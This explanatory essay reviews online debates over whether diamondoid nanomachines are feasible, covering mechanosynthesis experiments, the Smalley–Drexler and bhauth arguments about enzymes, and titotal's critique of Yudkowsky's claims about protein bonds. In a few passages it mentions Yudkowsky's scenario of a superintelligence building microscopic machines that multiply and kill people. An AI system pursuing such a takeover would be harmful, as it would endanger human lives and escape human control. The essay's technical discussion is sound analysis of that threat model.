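titotal concluded that apparently only one group had ever imaged the diamond surface atom by atom. Moriarty's email says something slightly different. It describes that group as the first to do so with an atomic force microscope, and adds that other researchers had already published images made with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which measures a small electric current between tip and surface.

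The team had more success with silicon, where they used a tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch. This showed that mechanical force could rearrange atoms in a controlled way, but it added no atoms to the surface. Researchers in Osaka had come closer to mechanosynthesis in 2003. Without using any voltage, they pressed a silicon tip onto a silicon surface until one atom came loose and stuck to the tip, then pressed the tip into the hole to put the atom back.

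The Nanofactory Collaboration planned four steps: make diamond by mechanosynthesis, assemble complicated parts under computer control, run many assembly lines in parallel, and build a nanofactory. According to titotal, it expected to finish the first three by 2023 and have nanofactories on sale by 2030. It never completed the first step, and titotal found that the project seemed to have ended in the early 2010s. But the timetable assumed generous funding. The Collaboration considered $1 million to $5 million a year ideal, but estimated that its members donated time and equipment worth only about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007, and that the total rose to about $800,000 a year once Moriarty's grant began.

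This failure is good evidence that the simulations had covered only a small part of the problem. The theorists had studied bond energies and stray hydrogen, but the experimenters failed because of tip repairs and surface preparation, which no calculation of the carbon reaction would have revealed. The failure is poor evidence about whether the reaction itself works, because the team never got far enough to try a loaded tip on diamond. The failures predicted in 2004 and the successes predicted in 2006 both remain untested. One group's failure after ten months with a difficult material also does not show that the method is impossible. titotal likewise regarded the project as honest research that, like most research, had not worked out.

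titotal asked Moriarty whether Yudkowsky's scenario was plausible. "We are a long, long, loooong way" from it, he replied. IBM researchers had spelled out their company's name in xenon atoms 33 years earlier, yet nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a microscope tip. Researchers mostly slid atoms across a surface, and routinely picking them up and putting them down was much harder. Moriarty was speaking about the state of human research in 2023 and did not discuss what a superintelligence might do.

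### Carbon on silicon

When titotal described research on diamond mechanosynthesis as "fairly dead", a LessWrong commenter replied that at least two private companies, and maybe a third, were pursuing it, but named only the possible third, Atomic Machines. titotal had found hardly anything in the literature after 2013, so the description was reasonable for published work on diamond, though not for mechanosynthesis in general. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, published a series of experimental results beginning in December 2025, with Freitas and Merkle among the authors. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company helped fund the work.

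The company's method avoids the problem of repairing tips. In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, a needle scans a surface, and the experimenter often does not know how the atoms at the needle's end are arranged. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) instead stood tall, identical molecules on a silicon surface and scanned them with a flat-ended silicon chip. Each molecule acted as a needle and produced an image of the chip.

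The molecules are also the tools, and the end of the chip is the workpiece. Each molecule has an adamantane cage containing one germanium atom, three legs that attach to the surface, and a pair of carbon atoms that point upwards and are capped by an iodine atom. The team removes the iodine by applying a voltage, which leaves the carbon pair highly reactive. Once a molecule has been used, they move the chip to a fresh one. They can renew the chip at least a dozen times by heating it to 1,200 °C, the same treatment that had made silicon much easier for Moriarty to work with than diamond.

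Barrera and colleagues first used these tools to remove single hydrogen atoms from the chip. They turned the voltage off, brought a molecule up to the chosen atom, and pulled back. This worked in 27 of 28 trials. The Ottawa result meets the standard Moriarty set in 2005. He had complained that nobody had yet demonstrated the most basic tool of mechanosynthesis, a reactive carbon pair that removes hydrogen, and he had refused to count experiments that used an electric field to do it.

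Five months later the company reported depositing carbon. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) first used voltage pulses to remove two neighbouring hydrogen atoms from the chip, exposing two silicon atoms ready to bond. They positioned a carbon pair between the two and raised it in steps of 50 picometres. According to their calculations, one end of the pair bonds to silicon, and the bond to germanium breaks as the tool retreats. The free end then swings over and bonds to the other silicon atom. The pair ended up in the intended position in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%.

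The tool's release of the carbon pair bears on titotal's doubt about the 2006 simulation. Cowie and colleagues had calculated that the pair's bond to the tool was about as strong as its new bond to silicon, and if anything slightly stronger. The bond to the tool still broke nearly every time, so bond energies alone were a poor predictor of which bond would break. This is only a partial test of the diamond simulations, though. The transfer to silicon releases energy overall because the carbon pair gains a second bond after the tool releases it, whereas Mann and his co-authors had calculated that the transfer to diamond would absorb energy.

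The most common identifiable failure, also familiar from the 2004 study, was that the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface instead of leaving its carbon behind. This happened in nine of 351 attempts across all the experiments. Preparing the site made a large difference. On bare silicon, where nobody had first marked out a site, the carbon pair settled in many different arrangements.

Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also added a second pair on top of one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms attached to the silicon at both ends, a structure nobody had reported before. A companion paper from the company, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), covers tools that add atoms and tools that remove them, including one suited to removing silicon.

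These results supersede titotal's statement that depositing a single pair of carbon atoms on a surface had "turned out to be too hard". They also show that a fairly rigid tool can steer a reaction without anything like an enzyme around it. But the experiments used a silicon surface at 4 kelvin (about −269 °C), and the carbon formed short chains, whereas in diamond every carbon atom bonds to four others. Yudkowsky's 2023 admission that nobody knew how to build such a lattice mechanically still stands. A four-atom chain, though very small, might just count as the rudimentary three-dimensional structure that Moriarty had found missing.

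Judging by the error rates, this work is still far from a nanofactory. Cowie and colleagues built a pattern of two four-atom chains in four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. If failures are independent, all four steps succeed about 70% of the time, and they place only eight atoms. Even at 97% per step, fewer than one attempt in twenty would get through a hundred steps without a mistake. The microbivore, the Collaboration's proposed medical robot, would contain many billions of atoms. A builder could check each step and repair the errors. The Ottawa team already takes an image after each approach, but with a laboratory microscope, one molecule at a time.

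## Whether rigid machines could replace enzymes

Living cells rely on enzymes, proteins that each speed up a particular reaction by gripping the molecules involved and changing shape around them. The designers of diamond tool tips hoped to do without enzymes by using a stiff arm to control where each molecule reacted. In April 2023 bhauth argued that this could not work inside a self-copying microscopic machine, because the machine would need enzymes for other purposes and would then have no use for the arms. The post opened with a quotation from a Nobel prizewinner who had made part of the same argument twenty years earlier.

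### Smalley against Drexler

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, closed cages of carbon atoms. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that molecular assemblers were impossible. He thought a machine would need several tiny fingers to control the atoms in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler protested in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 along with three further letters between the two men.

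Drexler called Smalley's argument about fingers a straw man. Since 1981 he had proposed positioning whole reactive molecules, not single atoms. He was right that nothing has to hold each atom, because the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours while it reacts. Smalley replied that a larger building block has more atoms that could move out of place and would need even more fingers, but this did not answer Drexler's point.

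Smalley's next objection was better. Drexler had written that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, need no such fingers, so Smalley asked where a nanobot would get its enzymes. If it carried them, it would need liquid water and nutrients inside, and it could make little that living things don't already make. Biology cannot produce a crystal of silicon, for example, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. Without water, the nanobot would depend on a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered. Smalley exaggerated when he wrote that enzymes work only in water. Chemists run some of them in nearly dry organic solvents, although most proteins lose their shape in those solvents.

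Drexler answered that his nanofactories would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming nanobots. Computers would control them, conveyors would move the parts, and positioning devices would bring molecules together. He argued that positioning has some of the effects of a catalyst, because it makes molecules collide in the best orientation more than a trillion times a second. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site could imitate the other effects of a catalyst or a solvent. The magazine also printed his scheme for depositing carbon, in which the tool pushes its cargo into a strained molecule, twists 90 degrees to break half of a double bond, and pulls to break the other half.

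None of this persuaded Smalley. He compared pushing molecules together to pushing a boy and a girl together, which can't make them fall in love. The molecules will react, he wrote, but usually not in the way you want. He expected positioning alone to control very few reactions. Any others would need "something very much like an enzyme", a large and intricate group of atoms that activates one molecule, brings in the other and adjusts the two until they react correctly. He ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of scaring children. He had just read 30 school essays on nanotechnology, and nearly half of the students who wrote them believed in self-replicating nanobots.

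Smalley and Drexler were also discussing different machines. Smalley kept asking about a nanobot that copies itself, while Drexler described a factory that would fit on a desk. Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria are closer to Smalley's nanobot. Yudkowsky nevertheless thought that Smalley had "made up an unworkable approach and argued against it", which is a fair description of Smalley's argument about fingers but not of his argument about enzymes. bhauth quoted both Smalley and Drexler and sided with Smalley.

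### bhauth's argument

The post has fifteen numbered points, some of them about metal parts and electric motors that Drexler's designs don't depend on. The main argument runs through about half of the points, and goes roughly like this:

1. Life has to control which reactions happen, and that takes catalysts that bind particular molecules. The catalysts must be flexible, both to grip their targets and to let a reaction that releases energy drive one that absorbs it.
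2. Flexible catalysts hold their shape partly through weak attractions, which fail at high temperatures and in most liquids other than water. Some organisms grow at 100 °C, but none could at 200 °C.
3. Building diamond takes intermediate molecules so reactive that they would destroy any enzyme, and the work has to happen in a high vacuum.
4. A microscopic machine cannot have a dry interior. Without water its parts clump together, and a vacuum would leak whenever the machine moved materials in or out.
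5. The machine therefore needs enzymes to capture energy and prepare raw materials. To make the enzymes it needs a ribosome, and to feed the ribosome it needs amino acids. At that point it is a living cell, and its rigid arms are useful only for building more rigid arms.

bhauth called the arms "a redundant side system to enzymatic life".

bhauth was attacking machines that are superior to living things, and explained that "too much energy" meant too much to compete with ordinary biology. That makes the argument easier to defend than a claim of physical impossibility, but it also proves less. A machine could waste a great deal of energy compared with a bacterium and still work.

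### Position and catalysis

Thomas Kwa doubted that such a machine needs selective catalysts. He argued that a catalyst in a cell has to pick out its target from many other molecules, while mechanosynthesis would put each atom in its specified place. bhauth replied, "No, that does not follow," but explained why only later, when the forum reviewed old posts. According to bhauth, holding a molecule in the right position affects the entropy of the reaction, but in many cases a catalyst is needed to reduce the enthalpy.

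To see the difference, picture a reaction as a walk from one valley to another over a mountain pass. The starting molecules are in the first valley and the products in the second. The pass is the awkward halfway stage, when the old bonds have stretched and the new ones have barely formed. The higher the pass, the slower the reaction. Its height, ΔG, has two parts:

ΔG = ΔH − TΔS

ΔH is the change in enthalpy, roughly the energy it takes to stretch and bend the bonds. T is the temperature, and ΔS is the change in entropy, a measure of how many ways the molecules can arrange themselves. Two molecules drifting in a liquid can be almost anywhere and face in any direction, but at the pass they must be together and correctly aligned. This makes ΔS negative, which raises the pass.

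An arm that holds both molecules in place lowers the entropy part of the energy barrier, but it doesn't make the bonds easier to stretch, so it helps less when most of the barrier is enthalpy. Suppose the barrier is 100 kilojoules per mole, of which 70 are enthalpy and 30 are entropy. At room temperature, the standard rate formula gives about one reaction every 15 hours. If the arm removes all of the entropy part, the rate rises to about three per second. A catalyst that also lowers the enthalpy by 30 kilojoules per mole, by forming temporary bonds with the molecules at the top of the barrier, raises the rate to about 600,000 per second.

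So bhauth's chemistry is correct, but a reaction can also get over its energy barrier by starting at a higher energy, as it does with the diamond tool tips. In the simulations that titotal reviewed, a loaded tip released about 3 electronvolts on touching the diamond, or about 290 kilojoules per mole, because its carbon pair was already highly reactive. Kwa raised these tips as a counterexample, since they look nothing like enzymes. The later experiments in Ottawa support Kwa on this point: their tools put carbon in the intended place on silicon 93% of the time without any enzyme. *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, a mailing-list post evidently about the same work, took it as proof that the sceptics had been wrong about sticky fingers. The work does show that one of these reactions can succeed, but Smalley's complaint was that few would, and the list is still short.

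bhauth told Kwa that the section of the post on diamond had already dealt with the tips. They need a vacuum, and something has to make the reactive molecules they carry. This is a good reply, but it moves the argument to different ground. Catalysts no longer seem necessary for the building step. They are necessary earlier, for turning stable raw materials into reactive ones. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to recharge its tips with acetylene, which a desktop factory could simply buy. Yudkowsky's machines would have to make something like it from carbon dioxide and water, two of the least reactive molecules around, and no arrangement of arms gets them past that.

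In the review, bhauth also wrote that an arm could lower the enthalpy by pushing or pulling on the molecule, but only with a lot of force, which requires a strong grip. bhauth thought a strong grip required a flexible holder made specially for that molecule, which would in effect be an enzyme.

The last step does not follow. A force of one nanonewton acting over a tenth of a nanometre does about 60 kilojoules per mole of work. That much force would usually break the weak attractions that hold an enzyme to its target, but an ordinary covalent bond can withstand it, and a tool tip holds its cargo by covalent bonds. The tip has to suit its cargo, but it doesn't have to be floppy. Drexler's twisting tool also uses mechanical work to weaken a bond.

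Kwa later guessed that if the two had kept going, they would have ended up arguing over the definition of "enzyme". That seems right, and Smalley's objection also depends on the definition. If "something very much like an enzyme" means a tool whose atoms are arranged to suit one reaction, Drexler had accepted the requirement when he proposed putting helpful chemical groups beside the reaction site. If it means a flexible protein in water, the Ottawa experiments are a counterexample.

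### Catalysts that bend

The longest reply to bhauth came from a user called DaemonicSigil, who liked the post but disagreed with much of it. One of DaemonicSigil's suggestions was a mostly stiff molecule, with many interlocking rings of atoms and a few single covalent bonds to serve as hinges. Two atoms joined by a single bond can usually rotate around it, so the molecule would change shape as an enzyme does, without needing weak attractions to hold it together.

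bhauth answered that proteins have both covalent bonds and weaker ones, and that if the whole structure were covalent they could not change shape. DaemonicSigil replied that bhauth was considering only the two extremes, a floppy chain and a solid crystal, and ignoring everything in between. bhauth didn't take this up.

DaemonicSigil had the stronger argument in this exchange. Chemists have already built covalent molecules that change shape in useful ways. Richard Jones, a critic of Drexler's approach, mentions one example in *The slow road to digital matter*: the molecular motors for which Ben Feringa shared a Nobel prize in 2016. The moving parts of those motors are covalently bonded. But a motor is much simpler than an enzyme, which recognises one molecule among thousands, changes it and lets it go. DaemonicSigil had shown that hinged catalysts are possible, but had not shown that a set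 of them could run a cell's chemistry.

The claim that controlled catalysis requires organic compounds is also too strong. Oil refineries use zeolites as catalysts. These are stiff, porous minerals that admit molecules of some shapes and keep out others. But they are far less selective than enzymes, and refineries usually run them at several hundred degrees. bhauth argued that a microscopic machine could not keep one part that much hotter than the rest, because heat leaks away too fast over such short distances.

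Flexible catalysts also let cells use one reaction to drive another. Cells store energy in a molecule called ATP, and when an enzyme breaks ATP down, the enzyme's change of shape can drive another reaction that needs energy. A rigid arm could also drive a reaction by pushing, but bhauth objected that it could not sense whether the reaction had happened except through a flexible tip, which would have all the problems of an enzyme. Drexler's approach was to choose reactions that rarely fail and to build in spare parts for when they do. The Ottawa tools still fail so often that their results must be checked with a microscope, and a machine the size of a bacterium would not have one.

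### A vacuum inside a microbe

Jones and the advocates of nanofactories had argued about stickiness long before 2023. After he published a critical article in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, Freitas and Merkle replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008) that several of the problems he raised were well-known research challenges, "not showstoppers". They listed adhesion first among the things he had confused.

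bhauth's version is that small parts in a dry compartment attract one another strongly for their size, so they clump and stop moving. DaemonicSigil proposed a machine in the form of a solid block with tubes and chambers running through it. Most of the tubes would hold water. The working parts would be fixed to the walls, where they could not drift together, and a few small chambers would hold gas or a vacuum for the steps that needed it. bhauth answered that any part with a moving arm would find the arm stuck to the wall. DaemonicSigil suggested mounting the arm on a stiff, negatively charged tower and giving the arm a negative charge as well, so that the two would repel each other. Nobody calculated whether this would work. But a fixed arm on a stiff support is the ordinary arrangement in Drexler's designs, so the claim that parts in a dry interior must clump holds only for loose or floppy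 ones.

The vacuum is a harder problem. DaemonicSigil pointed out that emptying a chamber takes energy equal to the pressure times the volume, which is tiny for a tiny chamber. For a cube 100 nanometres across, that is about the energy a cell gets from 1,200 molecules of ATP, which any bacterium could spare. But bhauth was more worried about leaks, because the machine must keep bringing in raw material and taking out products. Cells have transporters that work like airlocks, but bhauth expected some gas to get through with every load.

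A very small leak would matter. The same cube holds about 24,000 gas molecules when full of air. Even one molecule in the cube would be about two million times the nitrogen limit that Freitas calculated for a germanium tip, and it would typically hit the tip and spoil it within a thousandth of a second.

However, a leaked molecule that sticks to a tip is no longer loose, so it would ruin only about one tip, or none if the designer lined the chamber with something even more reactive to catch strays first. Whether the machine works depends on how many molecules leak in for each carbon pair it places. Nobody in the thread had a figure for that, so the leakage that bhauth called "inevitable" is a serious engineering problem but doesn't prove that the machine can't work. It is a problem only for microscopic machines, because a desktop factory can have an ordinary vacuum pump, as the laboratory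 microscopes in Ottawa do.

bhauth also asked how a machine with a diamond shell would divide. Diamond is so stable that at low temperatures there is no way to take carbon atoms off it again, so the machine could not open its own shell. Nor could it simply peel a finished part off the machinery that built it, as people peel plastic off the metal bed of a 3D printer, because covalent bonds would join the two.

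This objection is weaker than it sounds, because diatoms live in rigid glass shells and reproduce without dissolving them. The shell has two halves that fit together like a box and its lid, and when the cell divides, each daughter keeps one half and grows another. A diamond shell could have a seam too. bhauth did say that nobody can make interlocking diamond pieces, but that is a problem with manufacturing diamond at all, not with dividing. It is also too strong to say there is "no way" to remove carbon at low temperature. In simulations, germanium tips kept pulling the carbon pair back off the diamond, although that newly placed pair was easier to remove than an atom inside the crystal.

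Drexler might not have defended the diamond shell anyway. A blog post from December 2008, *Eric Drexler Renounces Diamond, Takes Vow of Poverty, Praises Fool's Gold*, quotes him as saying that diamond synthesis "seems almost irrelevant to progress toward advanced nanosystems". He thought it difficult and, at that stage of research, unnecessary, and he promised to explain why fool's gold was a better material. bhauth's objections to reactive carbon intermediates don't apply to a machine made of fool's gold, but because fool's gold is iron sulphide, the machine would need iron and could not build itself out of air.

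### Whether the arms would be worth having

Even in a machine that used enzymes for its basic chemistry, bhauth saw no point in adding rigid arms for other tasks, partly because the arms could not be aimed. At ordinary temperatures, thermal motion shakes molecules violently, and proteins move about so much that nobody can assume they are in the right place.

A commenter on *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, another LessWrong post, had pointed out that scanning probe microscopes routinely position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature, despite the same thermal noise. A part's typical thermal displacement is the square root of the ratio of thermal energy to stiffness. At a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. A holder a hundred times softer would wobble ten times as far, by more than a whole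 bond length. So bhauth's objection applies to arms made of floppy protein but not to arms that are stiff enough. The whole loop from tool to workpiece has to be stiff, however. One EA Forum commenter noted that a well-controlled arm doesn't help much if the workpiece is swaying at the end of a long lever.

DaemonicSigil suggested an assembler that would walk over the surface of the object it was building, one block at a time, following instructions such as "move one block left". Counting its steps would be enough to track its position, so nothing would need to be rigid. The blocks could be proteins that click together like Lego. bhauth replied that an efficient molecular motor also runs backwards, which would make the count wrong, and that preventing this takes energy. bhauth added that the instructions would require more information than the genes for a protein. DaemonicSigil answered that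 cells already use energy to make protein synthesis irreversible, and that walking would take little energy compared with making each block.

The step-counting assembler seems workable, but it has little in common with Drexler's machines. bhauth observed that it resembles the way cells build their internal skeletons. In the later argument over titotal's investigation, Muireall Prase argued that a designer who gives up diamond's stiffness tends to end up with biology's methods. Prase's point explains why DaemonicSigil's best answers to bhauth save the idea of new microscopic machines by making the machines more like living cells.

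Drexler himself, in his last letter to Smalley, expected engineers to begin with molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid, then use those to gain more and more control over position. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* describes his route as starting from existing biology and making it more machine-like. How far anyone can go along that route is disputed. In a 2005 debate at the University of Nottingham (recorded in Moriarty 2005), one speaker argued that biology proves some kind of radical nanotechnology is possible but does not necessarily prove that Drexler's kind is. Jones likewise notes that the approaches that have progressed, such as molecular motors and structures made of folded DNA, draw on how cells work and owe little to mechanical engineering.

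Prase's own criticism in bhauth's thread was about computers. *Nanosystems* describes a mechanical computer made of tiny sliding rods, in which the position of one rod blocks or frees another. bhauth had argued that such a computer would need long levers to indicate a position. A commenter called anithite corrected this, explaining that each rod represents a single on-or-off value, like a wire in an ordinary chip.

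Prase raised a more technical objection, about friction. The processes that turn a part's motion into heat also let heat push the part around, so a rod with more friction gets harder random pushes. According to Prase, Drexler had assumed about as little friction as a flawless block of diamond could have, whereas separate rods sliding and knocking against each other should have roughly a thousand times more. Prase first said that the rods would typically stray by about 0.7 nanometres, the distance at which the computer makes mistakes. anithite objected that the machine could hold the rods in place. Prase withdrew the 0.7-nanometre claim but still held that Drexler's friction figures were too close to the limits set by quantum mechanics to be right, and later linked to a written argument that the minimum friction was 100 to 1,000 times higher.

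Prase still thought the computer would eventually work if engineers kept making it larger and slower, but doubted that it could compete with ordinary transistors. When someone asked in the later review what had built on "grey goo is unlikely", bhauth first named an essay by Prase. The post's influence on Prase may have been limited, because an EA Forum commenter who was evidently Prase had already published a longer piece on *Nanosystems* by January 2023, three months before the post. One of its points was that the best real bearings have far more friction than Drexler's numbers allow.

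Competition matters to bhauth's argument because a self-copying machine that grows more slowly than bacteria might never take over anything. The bacterium *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes when food is plentiful. One commenter quoted a calculation by the physicist Jeremy England that it gives off less than six times the physical minimum of heat for growing at that rate, so no machine growing that fast could give off much less.

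Another commenter replied that copying is only one job. Newer chips take more energy and material to make than older ones, but manufacturers still make them because they run faster on less power. An AI could use something close to ordinary biology to multiply and gather materials, and save rigid machinery for products that biology can't make. bhauth answered a similar suggestion from DaemonicSigil by saying that the products would have to be better than what already exists, and that brains already do many tasks more efficiently than computers. The comparison with brains is a reason to doubt one product, the molecular computer, but it doesn't make rigid parts redundant in general.

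The argument that the arms are redundant is strongest for the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario, which would have to do everything itself: capture sunlight, turn unreactive gases into building materials, and copy all its own parts, including the parts that make parts. Any arm that didn't help with this would be a burden. bhauth gave no reason to think the arms would be redundant in a factory that runs on bottled acetylene and mains electricity.

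### Fifteen arguments at once

Few readers could judge the arguments. Kwa, who claimed no expertise in chemistry, complained that the post did not engage with the calculations in *Nanosystems* and made many unjustified assertions. Kwa could not judge Prase's argument about friction either, so Kwa set up a question about it on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts, and asked Prase to help word it. Deferring to experts would not have settled much, because Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that looked into the technology's risks, found little consensus about whether it is feasible.

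Another commenter worried that ruling out every design requires nearly all of bhauth's points to be right, and even ten independent points that are each 90% certain have only about a 35% chance of all being true. Someone replied that the points are not independent, because many proposals will fail for the same reason if evolution has already tried most of the useful possibilities. That is a reasonable answer, but the post relied on this idea about evolution more than it argued for it.

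When LessWrong reviewed the best posts of 2023, bhauth wrote that the points had "solid foundations" and redundant arguments behind them, retracted none of them, and regretted only some of the replies to comments. Kwa responded that the post would have been better with fewer points, because anyone who disagreed had to answer every one, each had subtleties that only an expert could settle, and the site had few experts. Kwa advised bhauth to choose a few points that were irrefutable, important and easy to follow, and thought the section on positioning arms could have been a separate post. bhauth answered that this advice conflicted with Kwa's other complaint, because Kwa also wanted to know what was wrong with the tool tips, and one of the other points explained that.

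bhauth was right that the points depend on each other, but that made Kwa's problem worse. Kwa had asked about catalysts and got an answer about vacuum, and the claim about vacuum rested on estimates of leakage and pumping energy that bhauth never gave. A shorter post could have included them.

During the same review, Martin Randall asked whether mirror life, which scientists had recently warned against making, had changed bhauth's mind. Mirror life would consist of organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, and it seems never to have evolved. Randall suggested that if evolution missed mirror life, it may have missed other things, even if diamond is not one of them. bhauth replied that a mirror organism would be no more capable or efficient than an ordinary one, only perhaps harder for immune systems to deal with, and that the post had been about machines that work better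 than life.

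## Whether biology is weak because proteins are weakly bonded

Yudkowsky argued that engineers could build machines the size of bacteria that outperform them. He said that living things run on proteins, which only weak forces hold together, so a machine with strong bonds instead would be tougher and pack more energy into the same space. In a December 2023 article, titotal disputed the claim about proteins and traced it through about fifteen years of Yudkowsky's writing.

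Yudkowsky's wording varied. In an early blog post, he listed "weak van der Waals forces instead of strong covalent bonds" among the flaws of the human body that he took as evidence against a designer. Van der Waals forces are weak attractions between atoms that are close together. Elsewhere he wrote that humans had worked out how to use covalent and metallic bonds in their technology, while biology "sticks to ionic bonds" and to proteins held by van der Waals forces, or "static cling, basically". On Twitter he gave the same reason for why algae are less tough than diamond, and added that a superintelligence should not find it very hard to repurpose ribosomes to build something with stronger bonds.

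The claim about bonds was supposed to explain how tiny machines could kill people. In *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, a page of his EA Forum comments, Yudkowsky described "a level above biology" where molecular systems are far stronger and have far higher energy density. He argued that designed machines a thousandth of a millimetre across could kill people more easily than bacteria, because they could rip apart cell membranes and white blood cells.

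### What holds a protein together

Chemists measure a bond's strength by the energy needed to break it. The figures below are mostly titotal's. The last column compares them with the thermal energy at body temperature, about 2.6 kilojoules per mole, which is roughly the energy that molecules constantly exchange when they collide.

| Attraction | Typical energy (kilojoules per mole) | Multiple of thermal energy |
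|---|---|---|
| Covalent bond | Hundreds (about 350 between two carbon atoms) | About 135 |
| Ionic bond | 170 to 1,500 | 65 to 580 |
| Hydrogen bond | About 10 | About 4 |
| Van der Waals force | 0.4 to 4 | 0.2 to 1.6 |

An ionic bond is the attraction between atoms with opposite electric charges, as in table salt. The figures for its strength apply to dry material, but water weakens the attraction between dissolved ions about eightyfold. A hydrogen bond forms when a hydrogen atom with a slight positive charge is close to an oxygen or nitrogen atom in another group.

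The chance that a random jolt can break a bond falls exponentially with the multiple in the last column. It is about one in 50 for a hydrogen bond and one in 10⁵⁹ for a bond between two carbon atoms. At body temperature, hydrogen bonds constantly break and re-form, while covalent bonds last until a chemical reaction breaks them.

A ribosome makes a protein by joining amino acids, small molecules of about twenty kinds, into a covalently bonded chain. The order of the amino acids is the protein's primary structure. Stretches of the chain then coil into helices or line up in sheets. Hydrogen bonds between different parts of the chain's backbone hold these shapes, called secondary structure. The whole chain then folds into its tertiary structure, which depends mainly on the side chains that stick out from the backbone. Opposite charges attract, more hydrogen bonds form, and oily side chains gather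 in the middle, away from the surrounding water. This gathering, called the hydrophobic effect, comes mostly from the way water behaves around oily surfaces, so it is not strictly a bond. Some proteins also have disulfide links, covalent bonds between sulfur atoms that pin distant parts of the chain together.

A protein's folded shape is not very stable. One LessWrong commenter put the energy favouring it in a typical protein at 21 to 63 kilojoules per mole, much less than the energy of a single covalent bond. At body temperature, only about one copy in 3,500 would be unfolded at the low end of that range, and one in 40 billion at the high end. But modest heating can unfold proteins without breaking their chains, as happens when an egg white is cooked.

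Yudkowsky was right that weak attractions largely determine a protein's shape, but he usually named the wrong ones. The main ones are hydrogen bonds and the hydrophobic effect. He also wrote that the forces behind a protein's mechanical strength are a hundred times weaker than the bonds in diamond. That is roughly right for van der Waals forces, but hydrogen bonds are about 35 times weaker.

### titotal's objections

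titotal ranked Yudkowsky's statements from most to least wrong. The worst was the flat statement that biology "sticks to" ionic bonds and static cling. Next came the phrase from the TED talk, "covalently bonded equivalents of biology", which makes the same mistake by implication. titotal could accept a version in which van der Waals forces hold proteins together and are much weaker than covalent bonds, and would not have written the article if Yudkowsky had left it at that. The other versions said "instead of" or "rather than" covalent bonds, and so told listeners that covalent bonds were absent or didn't matter.

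Some proteins also rely on covalent bonds for their final shape. Keratin, the protein in hair, horn and hooves, has many covalent disulfide links. Wetting hair loosens its hydrogen bonds, so hair that dries on a roller keeps the curl until it next gets wet. A perm survives washing because it breaks the disulfide links and re-forms them in new positions.

titotal's own chemistry needed some repair. The article included a rough count of the bonds in a diagram of a protein sheet, which came to 90% covalent and 10% hydrogen. An organic chemist who goes by skillissuer checked the article and broadly agreed with it, but did not think the count meant much, because many weak bonds together can be stronger than one covalent bond. titotal also crossed out a conclusion that proteins are "primarily" held together by covalent bonds, and wrote instead that several forces do the job and that their importance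 varies from protein to protein.

titotal also doubted that stronger bonds everywhere would be an improvement, since enzymes use weak ones to grip molecules and let them go. skillissuer thought this went a little too far, because some small catalysts have only covalent bonds and still work, although they are generally less active. The chemist added an advantage that titotal had missed. Cells can cut a damaged protein back into amino acids and use them again, because water can break the links between them. A broken piece of diamond offers no such easy place to cut.

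To find the source of the claim, titotal searched *Engines of Creation*, which Yudkowsky had cited, and found nothing about van der Waals forces or covalent bonds. Drexler praised the versatility of proteins and noted only that they are less durable than metal or diamond. Strong materials were an expected benefit of molecular nanotechnology, not its original purpose. A LessWrong commenter objected that titotal should have consulted *Nanosystems*, where Drexler worked out the physics.

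titotal's last objection was about the audience. Anyone with a background in chemistry or biology would stop listening on hearing of "covalently bonded equivalents of biology", and so would anyone who looked it up, while people who believe whatever sounds scientific would stay. titotal called this a "gullibility filter". It may well happen, but the comment threads cannot settle how often, because people whom the phrase had driven away would not have been there to comment.

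### The weakest link

Yudkowsky answered that he had been talking about where a material breaks. A frame of steel beams joined with Scotch tape is only as strong as the tape, even if most of it is steel. He thought most people assume that living things must give up strength to be able to heal and reproduce. He wanted to replace this "mystical balance" with a physical reason why flesh is weaker than diamond, so that people might accept that something could move and repair itself and still be as strong as diamond.

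The rule about weakest links applies to parts joined end to end, because each part carries the full load. Parts that lie side by side share the load, so enough weak ones can bear more than a single strong one. Yudkowsky made an exception for "clever arrangements of mechanical advantage", but the load-bearing tissues of plants and animals consist largely of such arrangements.

skillissuer's example was pulling one strand out of a solid piece of Kevlar or collagen. Breaking the strand takes about 350 kilojoules per mole and breaking one hydrogen bond about 10, so 35 hydrogen bonds match one covalent bond. If the strand forms a hydrogen bond with its neighbours every half a nanometre, then once about 18 nanometres of it lie inside the material, it will snap before it slides out. This is only a rough estimate, because the bonds nearest the pulled end take more than their share of the load and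 heat keeps breaking some of them. But even if it took ten times as many bonds, 175 nanometres would be enough, and a collagen molecule is about 300 nanometres long.

The polyethylene fibres used in ropes and body armour are a second and stronger counterexample to the comparison with static cling. Van der Waals forces are almost the only thing holding one chain to the next, but the chains are so long that the fibres are still very strong, at least along their length.

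Collagen is the main protein in skin and tendon, so it is a good test of Yudkowsky's claim about flesh. Hydrogen bonds hold its three chains together in a rope, and covalent cross-links tie each rope to its neighbours. Thomas Pilgrim, a commenter on the EA Forum, doubted that the weak bonds are the ones that break when flesh tears. Sweet pea seeds, which contain a compound that stops the body from making the cross-links, provide some evidence for his doubt. Animals that eat enough of them develop deformed bones and arteries that can burst. Covalent bonds between the ropes must therefore carry a good part of the load in healthy tissue.

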